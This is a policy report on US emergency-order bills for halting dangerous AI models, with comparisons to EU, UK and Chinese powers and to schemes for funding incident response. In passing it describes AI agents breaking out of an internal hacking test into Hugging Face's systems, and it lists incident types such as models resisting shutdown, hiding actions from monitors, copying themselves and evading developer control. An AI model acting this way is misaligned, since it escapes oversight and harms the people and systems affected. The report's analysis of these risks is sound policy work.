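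The order took effect within hours because it was issued through an "is informed" letter, a well-defined procedure. The uncertainty over what counts as an export did not make it faster. A law written for AI could allow equally fast notice. It might also require officials to establish some facts first, which would take time, though perhaps not much. Anthropic was already saying on the evening of 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable, and government testers could have checked that quickly.

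Ending the order took 18 days. Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When regulators ground a Boeing plane, the company knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again, because the rules are in writing, whereas Anthropic had to find this out through negotiation.

The June order was also poorly targeted. It took the models away from Americans and trusted defenders, while competing models that could do what Amazon had made Fable do stayed online. The NSA's request was much better targeted, since it covered a single line of research and let some teams continue. Asking experts for something specific can evidently work better than using the wrong law to compel a company, provided that everyone whose cooperation is needed is willing to give it.

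Trust suffered in both cases. Because the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not tell whether the June order was a safety measure or a punishment for the quarrel in February. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored one of the bills for dedicated AI powers, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can see and question its decisions. Public scrutiny would be harder for discoveries about encryption, where some secrecy is unavoidable, but officials could still publish who may order a pause and how long it may last.

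Loss of trust could also leave the government less well informed. It learned of the Fable jailbreak from Amazon and of the cryptographic weaknesses from the companies that found them. A company has less reason to report promptly if it expects the report to lead to an open-ended pause or the loss of a partner's product.

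## Emergency orders for AI in law and in proposed laws

Six weeks after the commerce secretary's order against Anthropic, members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed two laws that would let an official halt a dangerous AI model without having to apply an export rule beyond its usual scope. Both would create an *emergency order*, a binding instruction to a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a system at short notice. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give this power to the commerce secretary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the homeland security secretary.

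The sponsors introduced both bills on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would let an official act on a risk, while the Kill Switch Act would allow action only after something has gone wrong.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A listed incident that has already happened outside testing |
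| Decider | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Actions | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Any proportionate action, including cutting off users or shutting the system down |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
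| Review | Hearing at the Commerce Department; court review only after a final order | Petition to Homeland Security within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
| Money for the response | None | None |

### Acting on a risk

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The emergency power in section 8 applies to any company that has trained or started training such a model, however little it earns. To use this power, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price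 does not count as damage.

The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

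This list could cover the weapons-coaching chatbot that Australia's cyber framework misses.

The definition sets how large the disaster must be but not how likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar loss might be "material" to one secretary and trivial to another. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers almost any catastrophic risk, because a model can pose a risk today of a disaster that is years away. A court might well insist on a stricter meaning, but a company could not count on that when it received an order.

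The bill is also unclear about models that can do only what competing models can do. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do the same things as Fable. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available, so a company could argue that its model's help doesn't count because a rival's public model offers the same help. But a separate exception for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The first rule seems to favour the company and the second the government. Congress should choose between them, because this argument will probably come up in most disputes over a released model.

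### Acting on an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for harm, at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the harm must already have happened. The bill also covers some incidents that need not cause any damage, such as an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding a capability or an action from the software that monitors it. Another is a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill classes as a loss of control.

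That last category could be very broad. A coding assistant that removed a safety check without its user's permission could qualify. Shutting down a major model over this would be unreasonable, and the secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident. But a low threshold and a flexible response would in practice leave most of the decision to the secretary.

Waiting for an incident before acting could be disastrous if a system can copy itself to other computers, because switching off the original would leave the copies running. The bill partly deals with this by counting early warning signs, such as resisting shutdown, as incidents. But these signs help only if someone notices them, and a model good at hiding its actions may give no warning. The bill is also weak against misuse. If a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon but had not yet done so, there would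 probably be no covered incident.

The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action, though perhaps not early enough. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

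The most useful part of the Kill Switch Act may be its requirement that companies maintain, before any emergency, the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. An emergency order works only if the company can carry it out. Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days, and would have to consider milder measures as well, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, so at least one leading company can already shut down models on its own servers. Agents already working on other people's computers may be much harder to stop.

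The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, at cloud computing prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. For a company at that minimum, the maximum fine of $20 million a day would be about 15 times its daily revenue. Larger companies might find it cheaper to disobey, since one that earned $10 billion a year from a single model would take in about $27 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's fine is smaller, but an executive who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

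### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, two days before the sponsors introduced the bills, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that the breach began during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities and involved an unreleased model. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also names GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model OpenAI had publicly released earlier that month.

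In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a columnist complained that people were mostly treating the breach as an embarrassing mistake needing no new law. Congress took more interest in September, when Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company for information, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. By then the reported number of agents involved was in the hundreds.

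Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to this breach, but it might not have applied. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside a test. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had clearly left. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of one test.

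A second obstacle is the revenue rule. The bill applies to a company that offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model has no revenue, and even GPT-5.6, which came out in 2026, cannot have had any in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not cover a new model until the year after it first earned $500 million. The sponsors presumably did not intend this. Homeland Security could correct it when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days, but correcting the text would be safer.

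The FRONTIER Act would have fitted the breach better in most respects. It covers internal use, so it would have applied whether or not OpenAI had released the model, provided the model was large enough. The bill's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The scale of harm would have been harder to show, because the commerce secretary would have had to foresee more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, if OpenAI carried on as before. The secretary could have argued that agents able to break into one technology company might next break into a hospital or a bank. That would probably have been enough for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement, but it might not have been enough for a final one, particularly if OpenAI had already stopped the tests.

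Neither bill would have protected Hugging Face. An order issued on the day of the disclosure would have come after the break-in, and the Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Ortega's proposed 24-hour limit would be much better for an ongoing attack.

An order might still have prevented a similar incident. Commerce could have banned further hacking tests with the same models until OpenAI showed that it could contain them. Homeland Security could have required OpenAI to preserve its records and then checked that it did, which would have helped the Senate's investigators. If OpenAI took these steps voluntarily, the main benefit of an order would have been independent confirmation that it had taken them.

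A rule for containing such tests would have been more useful than an emergency order because it would apply before the test began. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such a rule to the bill and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September.

### Who could stop a bad order?

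A president who disliked an AI company could use either bill against it. The worry is reasonable after Anthropic's experience in 2026, and the bills address it quite differently.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to issue a provisional order before a final one. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the provisional order, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would end 7 days after that decision or 45 days after the company received the order, whichever came first. If the company requested a hearing on the first day, the provisional order would therefore end within 37 days, though a final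 order could follow.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding based on current facts. This is a better test than the one for renewing American national emergencies, but the official who gave the order also decides whether to renew it, as with the Michigan coal plant.

The bill would have solved one problem that prolonged the June dispute by requiring each order to state the conditions for ending it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. An order could also be narrow, such as one that banned a single use of a model or applied only until the company added a particular safeguard.

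The checks on a provisional order are weaker. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would hold the hearing, although the government would have to show its evidence and prove its case. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June order lasted 18 days, so an order like it could begin and end without a judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it. The secretary would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it.

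Once an order was final, the company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, which is a fairly deferential test.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company reach a judge sooner but would give it less protection afterwards. The company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days. But the order would have no expiry date, and the department would not have to say what would end it. If the company missed the court deadline or lost, the order would stay in force until the department chose to lift it. Adding a 30-day limit and written conditions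 for lifting the order would be easy and would make the bill much harder to abuse.

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to stop officials from avoiding its limits by using another law. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, and a company could ask a court to block any other order made on that ground. This addresses the weakness that let British ministers impose a lockdown under the less restrictive 1984 public health law. But it would work only if officials gave their real reasons. A commerce secretary who cited foreign military use, as Lutnick did in June, could claim to be acting on a different ground.

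### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic has proposed that the government should have to persuade a judge before suspending an AI model. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

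According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Hashim thinks the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, partly because it would prevent state courts from doing so.

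Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit shutdown powers, since they are the easiest part of an AI safety law for a hostile president to abuse. Bullock, who is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz was more critical. He took the draft as a sign that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules against any company.

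Anthropic has a commercial interest in the draft bill, and it had recently lost access to its own best product. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

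How much delay a court would add depends on the procedure. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when someone shows an immediate danger, but a judge who had to weigh technical evidence without deferring to anyone might need days. That could be too long in an emergency, particularly if the evidence were secret or still coming in.

A compromise would let the secretary act at once but end the order after about a week unless a judge extended it. This resembles the start of Ackerman's scheme for emergency powers, with a court in place of the legislature. The judge could apply a lenient test at first and a stricter one for each extension. The government would lose almost no time in a true emergency, and an official with a grudge would have to defend the order within days. A judge might wrongly release a dangerous model, but judges would already have that power over final orders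 under the FRONTIER Act.

### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model could itself do a great deal of harm. Suppose a 10-day shutdown costs the businesses and hospitals that use the model $50 million a day, or $500 million in total. Preventing a $1 billion disaster would justify that cost only if the disaster was at least 50 percent likely, while for a $100 billion disaster a probability of half a percent would be enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary shut down a model because of a fairly small chance of $1 billion in damage without having to consider what the shutdown would cost.

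The AI Kill Switch Act takes more account of users. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of a model. A company that received an order would have to warn its users as far as practicable. An earlier version would often be the best replacement, because it is already familiar and may lack the dangerous ability. But the company could switch users to it only if it had kept the old version and enough computers to run it.

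Neither bill requires users to prepare for a shutdown. If a water company could not run its pumps without one particular model, officials who knew this might hesitate to order that model shut down suddenly. Regular drills, in which a company switched a few customers to the backup for an hour, would reveal such dependence fairly cheaply and make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

### Copies that nobody can recall

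Ordering a company to delete a model does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Many companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter a copy without the developer's help.

The Kill Switch Act would barely apply to open-weight models. It covers companies that run a system and offer it to others over the internet, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights. A cloud company that ran the published model for paying customers might be covered if it earned enough from doing so.

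The FRONTIER Act is written more broadly, so an order would normally extend to altered versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. That might include a website that kept distributing the developer's files after learning of the order, but it would not include a student in another country who had downloaded the files the week before the order.

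For open models, the decision has to come before publication. The FRONTIER Act would allow that, because the secretary could restrict a model still in development. But an imminent risk would be hardest to prove at that stage, since nobody would yet have misused the model. The secretary would have to rely on tests and on the fact that publication is irreversible. The bill could help by requiring the secretary to consider irreversibility, which its definition of catastrophic risk does not do.

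Even for a published model, an order might have some value, because it could stop the developer from releasing improvements and take the copies that are easiest to obtain offline while hospitals or software companies prepared defences. But it would not remove every copy.

### Where the American bills stand

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

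Kill switches have supporters in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed one in October and hoped to pass legislation after the November elections. President Trump has also spoken in favour of kill switches, though he has warned that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose its lead over competitors. Lieu's position grew stronger on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him to their fourth most senior post.

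The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is before Guthrie's committee, is less settled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the committees could combine the bill with 11 other AI bills for a vote in December. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her fellow sponsor, who had not agreed to the changes.

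The main dispute is over state laws, not emergency orders. The July version would stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new AI models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. That is too few to override a presidential veto, or normally even to force a vote without some Republican support. A short bill about kill switches therefore seems more likely to pass than a long one that also settles the rights of the states. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) similarly identifies openings for bipartisan AI laws, but describes their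 scope and timing as uncertain.

In the meantime, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran. It plans to act as a rapid-response group after an AI incident, using its members' contacts to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could speed up a later investigation, but the caucus has no power to issue orders.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

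Article 93 of the EU AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 was designed for regulation rather than crises. The Commission can first examine the model and discuss remedies with the company, and it can make the company's promises binding instead of withdrawing the model. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although officials can shorten this in urgent cases. The Act sets no 45-day or 90-day limit like the American ones.

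The EU law would also have been hard to apply to the breach at Hugging Face. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before release. The Commission would have stronger legal grounds to act on a model that Europeans were already using.

In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can prohibit particular activities and requisition property. Ministers could presumably use them to shut a data centre if the event met the Act's tests. But they have never made such regulations, so they would have to work out how to close a data centre safely during the emergency.

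The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber regulation and let the technology secretary give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. This power is better suited to an attack on a data centre than to one launched from it. Lawyers might dispute whether it applied to a dangerous AI system running normally on computers that had not been compromised.

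China has prepared more through plans. Seven months after the national emergency plan of February 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency response guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sorts incidents by severity and covers preparation, monitoring, response and later review. It is advisory and gives officials no new powers.

Chinese officials already have powers under other laws. Rules from 2023 let them suspend a generative AI service when its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. The Cybersecurity Law also lets them restrict communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Companies have far less chance of resisting such an order in court than in the United States. But the 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so they would not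 clearly cover an experimental system inside a laboratory either.

A government cannot order a foreign company to shut down a system running entirely abroad. It can only ask that company's government to act, and the request has to reach the right official quickly. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported.

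## How the response to an AI incident could be paid for

An emergency order can take a dangerous model offline, but someone then has to find out what the model did, repair the damage and keep the services that depended on it running. Neither American bill provides money for this work.

### What the money would buy

Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test, copy themselves onto rented computers and break into several businesses and a group of rural hospitals. A response fund might pay for:

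- investigators, to work out which systems the agents reached and whether any copies are still running
- outside technical responders, to clear the agents out of networks whose owners have no security staff
- computing time, to search activity logs and rerun the agents safely
- emergency patching of the software flaws that let them in
- help for victims, such as cash to pay nurses while a hospital cannot send bills
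- replacements for services that officials have ordered offline

Patching can quickly become a large job. In April 2026 Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in its Firefox browser and shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A small water company could not do that much work without outside help. The report, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, recommends that insurers approve panels of AI response specialists before an incident, much as the EU does for cyberattacks.

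All of these are response costs. Compensating victims for their losses needs a different arrangement. Responders need money within hours, before anyone knows who was at fault, and tens of millions of dollars would help a great deal. Compensation can wait longer, but the sums may be enormous. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and no reserve fund could cover a disaster on that scale. Help for victims can be either a response cost or compensation. An emergency grant that keeps a hospital open is part of the response, while repayment of its lost income is compensation.

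### What governments have now

There seems to be no public fund reserved for AI incidents, though a small one inside a ministry's budget could escape notice. China may be closest to having one. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China is building a national risk reserve for AI insurance, backed by state-controlled insurers. The reserve is meant to encourage businesses to use AI, so it would presumably cover insured losses rather than pay for responders.

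In the United States, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund could help after a break-in by AI agents, but only if the homeland security secretary made a declaration. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the register of developers it would create. Neither 2026 bill would put its fines into a response fund, and fines would arrive too late to pay for the first weeks of a response. An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The center's staff could help investigators but could not replace a hospital's computers.

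Private insurance for AI incidents is also limited. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $50 million per customer and that OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. If a serious incident happened tomorrow, officials would probably have to take money from other programmes, as they did for Zika.

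### An emergency fund paid for by AI companies

*Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, a 2024 opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, argued that AI companies should pay for an emergency fund because they stand to gain so much from the technology. Under its proposal, Congress would set each company's contribution according to its revenue or the scale of its AI work, and an independent body would collect the money and pay claims.

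The idea does not seem to have gone further, and it would need a lot of work. The article would let the fund pay for rapid response, research on prevention, and help for people and communities affected by AI, and it counts mass unemployment as a possible emergency. A fund with such broad purposes could spend its whole balance on retraining workers and have nothing left for a cyberattack, much as old rebuilding projects drain FEMA's fund. The article also proposes that the independent body respond to claims for reimbursement, so a hospital would have to pay first and recover the money later.

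Raising enough money should be easier than deciding how to spend it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes a separate fund for testing AI models. Each leading company might pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Collecting 0.05 percent of that would raise $200 million a year, ten times the yearly instalment of the American cyber fund.

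### A levy in advance

The European Union has already made banks save for their own emergencies through the Single Resolution Fund, which helps authorities restructure or close a failing bank without a taxpayer bailout. A 2014 regulation gave banks in the EU's banking union, which is mainly the euro area, eight years to build the fund up to at least 1 percent of insured deposits. Each bank paid a yearly contribution based on its size and riskiness. By the end of 2023 the fund held about €78 billion, and the agency that runs it then paused regular contributions.

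A bank's shareholders and creditors normally have to absorb losses equal to at least 8 percent of its liabilities before the fund may absorb any. If the fund runs short, the agency can charge the surviving banks again.

These rules settle questions the 2024 article left open, including the target, the deadline and who loses money first. An AI fund could start much smaller. A levy of 0.1 percent on $400 billion of yearly spending would raise $400 million a year, or $2 billion in five years.

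The FRONTIER Act already defines a possible base for the levy. It classifies companies partly by their "AI-related development expenditures", and the minimum for its "large" category is $1 billion over three years. At 0.1 percent, a company at that minimum would owe about $330,000 a year. The definition in the U.S. House bill includes spending on security and evaluation, so the levy would also tax safety work, but Congress could easily exclude those two items.

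A more basic difficulty is that the amount spent on an AI model does not show how dangerous it is. A bank's deposits at least indicate how much its customers could lose, but a cheap model with poor safeguards might be more dangerous than an expensive one. Regulators could adjust the levy for risk, but they would have to agree on how to measure it, and developers would dispute the results.

Filling the fund would also take eight years, and an emergency may well come first. The Treasury could lend the fund its target amount on the first day and be repaid from the levy.

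### Payments called in after an accident

American nuclear law avoids keeping a large idle fund by collecting most of the industry's money only after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a second layer. Trout and colleagues put this layer at about $13 billion, though the figure changes with inflation and the number of reactors. They describe the government as the third layer, but the Act leaves Congress to decide after the accident how much more to provide.

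The second layer works partly because its cost is spread across so many reactors. The United States has a little over 90, so $13 billion comes to about $140 million per reactor. Five leading AI developers would each have to pay $2.6 billion to cover the same amount. The money would also arrive slowly, because the Act limits what operators must pay per reactor each year. The first layer can pay out much faster. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

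Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something similar for AI. A company that cannot pay all the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*, and it has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay. Under Friedman's scheme, its rivals would have to pay the rest. The riskiest rivals would pay the most, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue.

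Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $60 billion, but the developer can raise only $20 billion. If the formula assigns the developer's four rivals 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the remaining $40 billion, they owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion.

Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the company responsible had run out of money. This preserves the company's incentive to be careful, but its bankruptcy could be disastrous during an emergency, when its engineers may be the only people who understand the model. Friedman acknowledges that the company might be worth saving from bankruptcy, and suggests that rivals could instead pay once damages passed a fixed sum, treating the money as a loan to the company.

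The main attraction of mutual insurance is that each developer would have a reason to watch the others. There is some support for this from the nuclear industry, where Trout and colleagues credit the mutual insurer, which the power companies own together, with helping the industry police itself. But power companies lose little competitive advantage by letting each other inspect their reactors, whereas AI developers would be far more reluctant to let a rival examine an unreleased model. A mutual insurer with its own inspectors might avoid this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers could occasionally lend it engineers, and that it would fit into government emergency plans better than an ordinary insurance company.

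Rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held someone liable, as Friedman accepts. The model legislation summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make that easier by holding developers liable for catastrophic harm from their AI models even if they had taken care. The threshold would be 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. However, only developers that had contributed to the AI model would have to pay, and the summary mentions no fund or compulsory insurance. If those developers went bankrupt, victims could win in court and still receive very little.

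Liability for harm also doesn't cover incidents that officials stop in time, which might be expensive to contain but leave no victims to sue. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes extending liability to events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. The government could then recover the cost of a successful response, if the law counted its response costs as damages.

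### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Developers could also buy cover from investors, as Jamaica does for hurricanes and as *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes for AI catastrophes. The developers would pay the investors a yearly return, and a defined AI catastrophe would trigger the payout.

Reti and Weil calculate the developers' yearly payment as the average yearly loss that investors expect, plus a multiple of that loss that investors demand for taking the risk. They set the expected loss at 2 percent of the investors' money and the multiple at 4 to 6, which gives a yearly payment of 10 to 14 percent. Five developers paying $10 million each could therefore buy between about $350 million ($50 million ÷ 0.14) and $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.10) of cover.

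| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 2% | A guess, since there is no record of such losses |
| Risk multiple | 4 to 6 | A judgement, based on about 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds |
| Premium per developer | $10 million | A guess at what companies with large safety budgets would accept |
| Number of developers | 5 | An assumption that all five would take part |

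The amount of cover depends most on the assumption that investors expect to lose 2 percent a year, and nobody has good evidence for that figure. The same $50 million would buy $180 million to $250 million of cover if they expected to lose 4 percent, and $1.4 billion to $2 billion if they expected to lose 0.5 percent.

The formula may also count the expected loss twice. Bond investors usually define the multiple as the whole payment for risk divided by the expected loss. By that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 means a yearly payment of 8 to 12 percent, and $50 million would buy about $420 million to $625 million of coverage. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the 2 percent expected loss.

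By Reti and Weil's figures, the developers would pay $50 million a year for cover that would pay out an average of $7 million to $10 million a year. That is a much worse ratio than Jamaica gets, but the full cover would be available from the first day. A reserve funded by the same payments would take seven to ten years to reach that level.

Even $500 million is half the $1 billion in property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory. Until then, the bonds would be more useful for response costs than for compensation, provided they paid out quickly.

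How quickly the money arrives depends on what triggers payment. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster but might not match the harm. Reti and Weil also consider paying when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which would avoid having to blame one company. As a compromise, they suggest setting the money aside when a technical trigger is met and releasing it after a court confirms liability. That would protect investors from false alarms, but responders would have to wait for the court's decision before receiving the money.

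Readers of AI Frontiers asked who would be responsible if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers worked together. A trigger based on industry-wide losses deals with the second case better because it doesn't depend on identifying one responsible developer. The first case is harder because someone still has to decide which losses AI caused.

The bonds might encourage caution, because a developer's payments would depend partly on an independent safety score. But Trout and colleagues doubt that investors can judge these risks well, since developers know much more than anyone else. They note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover even in the cyber insurance market. Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It might also mean that investors did not understand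 the bonds.

### Choosing between them

| Design | Speed | Proof of cause | Shared losses | Caution | If AI companies lose their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded emergency fund | Slow if it only reimburses claims | Claimants show that AI caused the loss | Companies share by revenue or scale | Careful and careless companies pay alike | Existing balance survives |
| Levy in advance | Days | An official's finding can be enough | Companies share by size and risk | Owners lose first and riskier companies pay more | Existing balance survives |
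| Payments after the event | First layer fast, the rest slow | Usually a judgment or settlement | Rivals share what one company cannot pay | Rivals have reason to watch each other | Rivals may be unable to pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Days to years, depending on the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Best with an industry-wide trigger | Riskier companies pay more if the safety score is sound | Existing cover survives, but investors may not renew it |

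The designs differ most in how they would work if AI companies lost much of their value. After a nuclear accident, an electricity company can usually still earn money from its other power stations. A developer that sells only AI might lose most of its income if officials shut down its main model, and its rivals might lose customers and investors at the same time. Under Friedman's scheme, these companies would then owe billions of dollars when they were least able to borrow. Large companies with other businesses, such as Google, could probably still pay, but they might have to cover nearly the whole bill.

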